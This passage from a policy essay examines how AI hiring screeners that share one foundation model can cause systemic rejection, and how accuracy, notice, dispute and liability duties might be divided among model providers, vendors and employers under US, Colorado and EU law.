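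Each employer might have to accept a less accurate tool, but the market would not necessarily hire worse applicants. In Peng and Garg's model, many firms with separate and much noisier evaluations can together hire better applicants than the same firms with one good algorithm. This depends on extreme errors being rare. If they are common enough, firms in the model hire the applicants with the luckiest scores, and hiring becomes random.

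The benefit of using different vendors also depends on their errors being independent, which is difficult to arrange. Leading language models tend to make the same mistakes, and in the simulation by Kim and colleagues, employers gained more from accurate models than from varied ones. A rule that required employers to use different vendors could therefore reduce accuracy and still give applicants little variety.

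Even independent evaluators would all see Ann's unpaid debt if they bought the same credit report. Variety would help her only if some of them gave the debt less weight or didn't look at it. When records are accurate, a market with several evaluators probably needs some that use different information, such as a landlord who accepts proof of rent payments instead of a credit score.

### Expiry dates for assessments

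A vendor could also delete its own assessments after a fixed time, as bureaus delete old debts. Pymetrics effectively did this when it reused game results for 330 days and then asked for new ones. The length of the period matters more when results depend more on luck. Suppose a capable applicant has a 20% chance of a bad session. If one result is stored and reused, that applicant has a 20% chance of being marked down for the whole 330 days. If the applicant instead plays a new session for each of five applications, the chance that all five go badly is about 0.03%.

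But new sessions help weak applicants too. Someone with a 20% chance of a good result in each session would have a 67% chance of getting at least one good result if they took five. The vendor could reduce the effect of good and bad luck by averaging all recent sessions, but applicants would have to spend more time playing games.

Letting old assessments expire reduces accuracy only slightly if they no longer predict much. A vendor with data on later performance could check this, as Dobbie and colleagues did with bankruptcies removed from credit reports. But expiry achieves nothing if the vendor rescores the same résumé and gets the same result. A model might also infer what the vendor deleted from the remaining data. For example, a 50-year-old with only three years of credit history may look like someone who once went bankrupt.

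### A second look by a person

After a set number of rejections, such as five, a vendor could send an applicant's next application to a person who reads it without seeing the score. In the earlier model with a rejection rate of 40% and a correlation of 0.2, about 5.7% of people would be rejected by their first five employers. For a position with 2,404 applications, the pymetrics average, someone would have to read about 140 of them if every applicant had already applied to five employers. The actual number would be far lower because most people in those records applied only once.

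The reader would probably let through some applicants whom the software had rightly rejected. In the same model, someone with five rejections has a 73% chance of a sixth, partly because of real weaknesses. People also share prejudices. Jain and colleagues reject human inconsistency as a substitute for a planned lottery partly because social biases concentrate bad outcomes on marginalised groups.

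The biggest danger is that an employer could see the count of someone's rejections. To know when a person has reached five, the vendor has to keep a record of their rejections across employers, which would be more damaging than almost anything in a credit file if an employer saw it. The vendor would have to hide the count from its customers and mix these applications with others chosen at random, so that the person reading them couldn't guess why they had been sent.

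### Counting rejections across employers

These remedies are hard to judge without knowing how many people a vendor's software rejects everywhere. A vendor could regularly calculate this number from its own records and compare it with the independence baseline, as Bommasani and colleagues did for pymetrics. Measuring this doesn't change any score, so it doesn't reduce accuracy.

A high figure would need careful interpretation, because it may reflect unqualified applicants rather than a faulty model. Setting a target would be even riskier, because a vendor could meet it by recommending every applicant for at least one undemanding job, without improving anyone's chances of getting the work they wanted. Regulators should therefore look at the positions people applied for, and ask vendors to explain a high figure rather than simply lower it.

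A vendor also has little reason to publish a figure that makes it look bad. Pymetrics gave the researchers its data under an agreement that it could not edit or veto their findings, but few companies are likely to volunteer for that. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to create new ways for independent researchers to get such data. A single vendor's records would still not show when several vendors reject the same applicant because their products run on the same foundation model.

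## Which duties would carry over to foundation model providers

Under current US law, a foundation model provider is probably not a consumer reporting agency, so most of the Act's duties don't apply to it. But if the model itself has a fault, the provider may be the only company that can fix it for every vendor at once.

### One update and 200 employers

Suppose 200 employers use a vendor's résumé screener. For each application, the vendor's software sends the résumé and the job description to the provider's model, which returns a score from 0 to 5. The employers reject everyone who scores below 3.

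One night the provider replaces the model with a new version that is better at most tasks but scores people with a career break of a year or more about half a point lower than before. Nobody intended the lower scores, and the facts in the résumés are correct.

Each employer gets 500 applications a month, including 50 from people with such a break. Before the update, 30 of those 50 get a passing score of 3 or more, and afterwards 25 do. A difference of five between two months is about what chance would produce, so an employer that counted would see nothing odd. But in the vendor's totals across all 200 employers, the number who pass drops from 6,000 to 5,000 out of 10,000, which is about 14 times the usual month-to-month variation.

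The vendor would still have to think of comparing people with and without career breaks. The provider couldn't make that comparison unless it stored and read the résumés.

Either company could find the fault more easily by scoring 100 made-up résumés with a career break under both versions. If a score typically varies by half a point from run to run, the average change would be accurate to within about 0.14 points, which is more than enough to detect a half-point drop. Scoring the same résumés without the break would show whether the break was the cause. The test works only while the old version is still available.

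### Four tests for placing a duty

A duty makes most sense for a company that passes four tests:

1. It holds the information that the duty concerns.
2. It can correct the fault.
3. Its correction would reach every deployer affected.
4. It knows what deployers use the evaluation for.

A credit bureau passes all four when its file contains a false debt. It holds the file, can delete the debt, and sends the corrected version to every later customer. It also knows why its customers want reports, because the Act limits the purposes for which it may supply them. The career-break fault is harder to assign:

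| Test | Provider | Vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the information | Both versions of the model, but perhaps no résumés | Résumés and scores from all 200 employers | Its own applicants, and whom it interviewed |
| Can correct the fault | Yes, in the model | Partly, in its own product | Only by overriding scores |
| Correction reaches every deployer | Yes, if vendors use the corrected version | Its own 200 customers | No |
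| Knows the use | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |

The vendor could go back to the old version, if the provider still offers it, or tell the model to ignore career breaks. Either would help its own customers, but applicants scored by other vendors would keep getting the lower scores. The provider can fix the model for everyone, but only the vendor can recalculate the scores that employers have already received, and only those employers can reconsider the applicants.

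The four tests don't deserve equal weight. A company can get missing information from another company, and it can ask its customers how they use a model. But learning of a fault doesn't enable an employer to retrain the model. Lawmakers should therefore assign the duty to correct a fault to the company that can correct it most widely, and require others to share information when that company would otherwise not know enough.

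### The duties one by one

| Duty | Provider | Vendor | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy procedures | Needs changing: advance notice of new versions | Fits: test each version before using it | Check that the score suits its own jobs |
| Measuring errors | Needs changing: keep old versions | Fits | Supply data on outcomes |
| Notice to applicants | Does not fit | Name the model and version | Fits |
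| Access | Fits only if it keeps files on people | Fits | Pass requests on |
| Disputes | Needs changing: investigate patterns that vendors report | Fits | Reconsider the decision |
| Limits on use | Needs changing: ask customers about their use | Fits | Fits |
| Time limits | Fits only stored requests | Fits | Fits its own copies |
| Liability | For breaches of its own duties | Fits | Fits |

#### Accuracy and error measurement

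A provider can't sensibly promise that a résumé screener will be accurate, because it doesn't choose the job requirements and the vendor's instructions can change the scores. A workable version of the accuracy duty would instead require the provider to announce each new version of its model 30 days ahead and keep the old one running in the meantime. The vendor could then test the new version on its 100 résumés before using it to score real applicants, and the provider wouldn't have to anticipate that career breaks mattered.

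The Colorado General Assembly has passed a similar law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which regulates automated systems that influence decisions on jobs, loans, housing and several other things. It covers decisions made from January 1, 2027. A "developer" must tell deployers about any "material update", including a change to a model's parameters that is likely to affect results relevant to the system's intended use. Public release notes are enough if the developer also tells each deployer directly that they have been published.

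The Colorado rule has two weaknesses in a case like this one. The developer has to give notice only "within a reasonable time", which could be after the new version has started scoring people. It also has to give notice only if it knows, or reasonably should know, that the update is likely to matter. A provider that updated its model to improve its mathematics might not expect hiring scores to change. A duty to announce every new version would avoid disputes about what the provider should have known, but vendors would get many notices about changes that didn't affect them.

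The provider would be responsible for making old results reproducible, while measuring errors would fall mainly to the vendor and the employers. Bommasani and colleagues could calculate how hundreds of pymetrics models would score the same people because those models always gave the same output for the same input. A language model's scores can vary between runs, and nobody can rerun a version that the provider has deleted.

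Colorado requires developers and deployers to keep records for at least three years, including version identifiers and logs of changes, but it does not require anyone to keep the model. A version number identifies the model that scored someone, but finding out how that model would have scored the same person without a career break requires running it again. Providers should therefore store retired versions for as long as applicants can sue, which is up to five years under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. They would not have to keep offering those versions to customers, but they would have to run one when a regulator asked or a large batch of disputes required it.

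#### Notice and access

The provider usually has no contact with applicants and doesn't know whom an employer rejected, so notices have to come from the employer. But a notice could usefully name the model. In Colorado, a rejected applicant will be able to ask for the name of the system, its version number and its developer. For a screener built on another company's model, an employer might give only the vendor's name. If ten employers using three vendors turned Ann down, she would then know the vendors' names but not that all three screeners used the same model.

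Access is also the vendor's job if the provider keeps no file on Ann. The vendor can show her the facts it used and the score. Explaining the score looks harder, because the vendor didn't build the model and may not know why it penalises career breaks.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet then gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. It said it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting" and that trade secrets protected the rest.

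The court ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, and neither would a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

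A résumé vendor can produce that kind of explanation without understanding how the model works internally. It can rerun Ann's résumé without the career break and tell her how much the break lowered her score. The duty to explain can therefore stay with the vendor, as long as the provider keeps the model version that scored her résumé available.

The ruling also requires a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Lawmakers could use the same procedure when a provider refuses to answer a vendor's question about a fault.

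#### Disputes

A single complaint would not reveal the career-break fault, but a pattern of complaints might. Suppose the vendor normally receives 50 disputes a month, five of them from people with career breaks. If 2% of the 1,000 people who newly fall below the cut-off complain, the vendor will receive 25 disputes from people with breaks instead of five, while a typical employer will see one extra dispute every ten months.

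The vendor could then run its made-up résumés and send the results to the provider. If three vendors with different products reported the same problem, the provider could be fairly sure that the fault was in the model rather than in one vendor's instructions. No vendor could know that from its own records. This is probably the strongest reason to give vendors a way to report to providers.

A provider that confirmed the fault should have to tell every customer that uses the model for such decisions, including those that hadn't reported anything. The Act has a similar rule for furnishers, which must tell the other nationwide bureaus when a dispute leads them to find a mistake. Each vendor would then have to recalculate its scores and send the new ones to employers.

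#### Limits on use

If a court decided that AI hiring vendors are consumer reporting agencies, they might have to require each employer to certify that it follows the Act's rules, according to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026). A provider can't check the purpose of every request to a general-purpose model, but it could ask each business customer at sign-up whether it will use the model to help make decisions about jobs, credit, insurance or housing. Customers that answered yes would get the notices of updates and the right to report faults.

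A provider could instead forbid such uses, which would help it qualify for an exemption from Colorado's law. The exemption covers technology that gives consumers information or generates content for them in ordinary language, as long as nobody markets, configures or intends it for these decisions and an acceptable-use policy prohibits using its output in them. The statute doesn't explicitly require the provider to enforce the policy.

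An unenforced ban on scoring applicants with a model could leave them worse off than allowing it with conditions. Employers that ignored the ban would have good reason to hide their use from the provider. They probably wouldn't report faults, and the provider wouldn't know to warn them about updates. A ban should therefore relieve a provider of its duties only if the provider makes a real effort to find and stop customers that break it.

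#### Time limits and liability

Time limits fit whoever keeps dated records about people, which is usually the vendor. They apply to the provider only if it stores requests containing résumés. The seven-year rule does not obviously apply to a model's parameters, which contain no separate entry for Ann to delete. But applicants need the provider to keep retired versions of a model for longer.

Liability is a provider's greatest risk, because one fault could affect people at thousands of employers. A provider should be liable for breaching its own duties, for example by replacing the model without notice or ignoring the reports from the three vendors. Holding it liable for every score that turned out too low would be unreasonable. If it gave 30 days' notice and a vendor never tested the new version, that vendor should bear the loss.

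Colorado takes a similar approach in discrimination cases. A court must divide fault between developers and deployers according to each one's share in the violation. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. The law also voids contract terms that shift a company's liability for its own discrimination to the other, with an exception for developers whose product a deployer used in an unintended way. This could matter a good deal because many AI vendors now limit their liability by contract.

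Dividing fault may be fair to the companies but leave the applicant undercompensated. Suppose a court values Ann's loss at $10,000 and assigns half the fault to the provider, 30% to the vendor and 20% to the employer. If each owes only its own share, and she has sued only the vendor because she had never heard of the provider, she gets $3,000. She would be better off recovering the full $10,000 from the vendor and leaving the vendor to claim the provider's share. Colorado's law does not change existing rules on such joint liability.

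### Whether Colorado's law reaches the provider

Colorado's definition of a developer includes a company that makes a component and designs it, markets it or contracts to supply it for use in a decision-making system. A provider that signs a contract to supply a hiring vendor would probably qualify. But a company is not a developer if someone built its component into the system without its actual knowledge, or if an unconnected company modified its product in a way that changed the intended use. A provider of a general-purpose model could try to rely on either exception.

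The exception for lack of knowledge is more troubling, because it gives a provider a reason not to ask what its customers are doing. A better rule would also cover a provider that could easily have found out.

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published on August 11, deal with the chain of companies more directly. They describe a "midstream developer", which builds another company's system into its own product, such as a company that sells an application built on other companies' large language models. That company would have to make reasonable efforts to get the documentation that the statute requires from the makers of those models, and pass it on to its customers.

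That documentation covers intended uses, known limitations and the types of data used in training. It wouldn't have mentioned the career-break fault, which nobody knew about. Both the statute and the draft's rule on midstream developers direct information from the model's maker down to the deployer, but neither creates a channel for a vendor to report a fault back to the maker.

The draft goes further than the Act for applicants in some respects. After a rejection, the employer would have to give the main reasons, any score that was among them, and any inference about the person, with the data behind it. Someone with a career break might therefore learn that it had counted against them. The statute also lets rejected people correct false facts and ask for a human review, as far as that is commercially reasonable, but it explicitly does not require anyone to correct a prediction or a score.

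Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a company will usually have 60 days after a warning to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless it has broken the law knowingly or repeatedly. The provider in the example could avoid a penalty by restoring the old model on the 59th day, but the rejections from those two months would still stand.

Colorado passed this law in May 2026 to replace a broader one from 2024. A federal court had temporarily blocked enforcement of the older law on April 27 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The new law drops the general duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the compulsory risk-management programmes (Davis Polk, *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, 2026). Those were the parts most like a duty of accuracy. The remaining duties are mostly to disclose information, keep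 records and reconsider rejected applicants.

Even the law's start date is conditional. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says that the law takes effect on January 1 only if the attorney general finishes the required rules by then, and that a federal task force is assigned to challenge state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) said in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay it.

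### When a score is itself the decision

European law has reached upstream suppliers by a different route. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the *SCHUFA* case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights. It said, much as vendors of hiring software often do, that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

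The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone. The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself such a decision when the credit bureau's customer "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to deal with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The CJEU's main practical argument was that the law would otherwise leave a gap. If only the lender made a decision, only the lender would have to explain it, and lenders generally don't know how a score was calculated. SCHUFA knew, but would have owed no explanation. Under the ruling, calculating such a score is unlawful unless the person has explicitly consented, a contract makes it necessary, or a national law with suitable safeguards allows it. Those safeguards include a right to challenge the decision and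 have a person review it.

In the EU, what customers do with a score can be decisive. But the US Ninth Circuit, considering a similar question in October 2019, rejected the Zabriskies' argument that a company's purpose depends on what its customers inevitably do with its findings.

Whether the rule applies to a score depends on facts that the vendor may not know. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that SCHUFA's score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about banks. The same résumé score could be a decision at an employer that rejects everyone below 3, but only advice at one that reads every application. A vendor with 200 customers would have to find out how each one uses the scores, or treat every score as a decision.

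The ruling probably doesn't make the foundation model provider a decision-maker too, even though the vendor in the example passes the model's score on unchanged. The GDPR puts these duties on the "controller", the company that determines why and how to use the personal data. A provider that only handles requests on a vendor's behalf is more likely to be a "processor", with fewer duties. The gap that worried the court is also smaller here, because the vendor can explain a score by rerunning the model with different facts, unless the provider has deleted the version that produced the score.

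### The EU AI Act and California

The EU's AI Act divides duties between "deployers" and "providers", its term for the companies that develop AI systems. In the example, the provider is the screener's vendor and the deployers are the employers. Analysing CVs and assessing loan applications both count as "high-risk" uses, according to Euronews (2025). Companies that develop such systems will have to handle technical documentation, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents.

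Most of this has not yet taken effect. The high-risk rules were due to apply to such systems from August 2, 2026, but amendments that came into force on July 27 moved the date to December 2, 2027. The rules will cover a system already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The exemption for older systems raises the question of whether replacing a foundation model counts as a substantial modification. Suppose the vendor starts selling its screener in November 2027, and the provider replaces the model the following spring. If the replacement counts, few screeners built on regularly updated models will stay exempt for long. If it doesn't, a vendor could keep an exempt product for years while its scores came from a series of new models.

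The amendments also made the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company. A provider that sold its own résumé screener would therefore answer to one supervisor for both the model and the screener. That rule doesn't apply when the vendor and the model's maker are separate companies, as in the example, so regulators in different places might each see only part of the same fault.

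California's civil rights rules on automated hiring apply mainly to employers, though a vendor may count as the employer's agent, according to Holland & Hart. If more women than men have career breaks, the fault could lead to a claim under these rules. The provider would be a less likely defendant than the vendor, because the employers have not delegated any of their hiring to it.

California also regulates automated decisions under its privacy law. Its rules exempt various kinds of data that Colorado's law covers, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado publishes draft ADMT regulations* (2026).

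### Objections to placing duties upstream

In TechTarget, the lawyer Jon Polenberg argues against upstream duties on the grounds that the developer of an AI tool doesn't choose whom to evaluate, start the evaluation or control what an employer does with the result. "Responsibility follows control, not code," he writes. He was defending vendors such as Eightfold, but the argument is stronger for a foundation model provider, which may never have heard of the employer.

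Polenberg's principle is a good reason not to make the provider answer for an employer's cut-off or a vendor's instructions. But the provider did control the update. Only the provider could choose when to release the new version, whether to warn anyone and whether to keep the old one. The duties proposed here mostly concern those choices, so the principle supports dividing responsibility among the companies rather than leaving the provider out.

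Privacy is a more practical difficulty. A vendor may have promised applicants that nobody else will keep their résumés, and the provider's contract may forbid its staff to read them. In the EU, the GDPR requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and keep it only as long as necessary. Requiring providers to monitor every request for signs of unfair scoring would conflict with these commitments and rules. It would also create a huge new store of information about job applicants, the sort of thing that alarmed Congress in 1970.

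For that reason, a provider should keep models and test results rather than résumés. The vendor already has the applicants' data and can keep the inputs needed for disputes. When the vendor reports a fault, it can send made-up résumés that reproduce the problem. A few faults may appear only with real résumés, and the vendor would then need the applicants' permission or have to remove identifying details before sending them.

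Small companies might find the duties hardest to afford. ZwillGen says that no existing state law on AI in hiring requires nearly as much as the Act would, and that complying could be a substantial burden. If testing a new version of the model costs a vendor $20,000, for example, that is $100 per customer for a vendor with 200 employers and $2,000 per customer for a vendor with ten. If small vendors left the market, more employers would share the remaining evaluators, which would make systemic rejection more likely.

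Some upstream duties would reduce this problem. If 50 small vendors build on the same model, a provider that ran a common set of hiring tests and published the results would save each vendor part of the $20,000. The cost for small model providers is harder to avoid. The EU's amendments offer simpler documentation and tailored limits on penalties to companies that have fewer than 750 employees and meet certain financial limits. But a small company can make a widely used model, so it would be better to base exemptions on how many people a model is used to evaluate. Every fixed cost would still favour large firms to some extent, which is a good reason to start with cheap duties such as advance notice.

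The last objection is that vendors change models so much that the provider can't know how the modified models will behave. In the tests with RoBERTa, the amount of shared failure depended on how developers adapted the model. Employers shape the results as well. At pymetrics, each client chose which of its current employees the model would learn from, and some clients got results in red, yellow and green while others got five tiers.

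Heavy adaptation makes a fault harder to predict, but the vendor may still be able to trace it. The vendor can run its test résumés through the old and new models, first with very simple instructions and then in its finished product. If scores for résumés with career breaks drop in both tests, the new model is probably responsible. If they drop only in the product, the vendor should check its own instructions and settings first.

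Adaptation matters more when a provider lets anyone download the model. A vendor that runs its own copy can keep the same version for as long as it likes, without surprise updates. But the provider can't withdraw a faulty copy and may not know who has one. The provider therefore fails the third test, because a correction would reach only the vendors that chose to install it. Its duties would have to be lighter. It would have to describe the model's known limits, accept reports of faults, and publish confirmed ones where every user could find them. The vendor would then have a duty to check for those notices and replace its copy.
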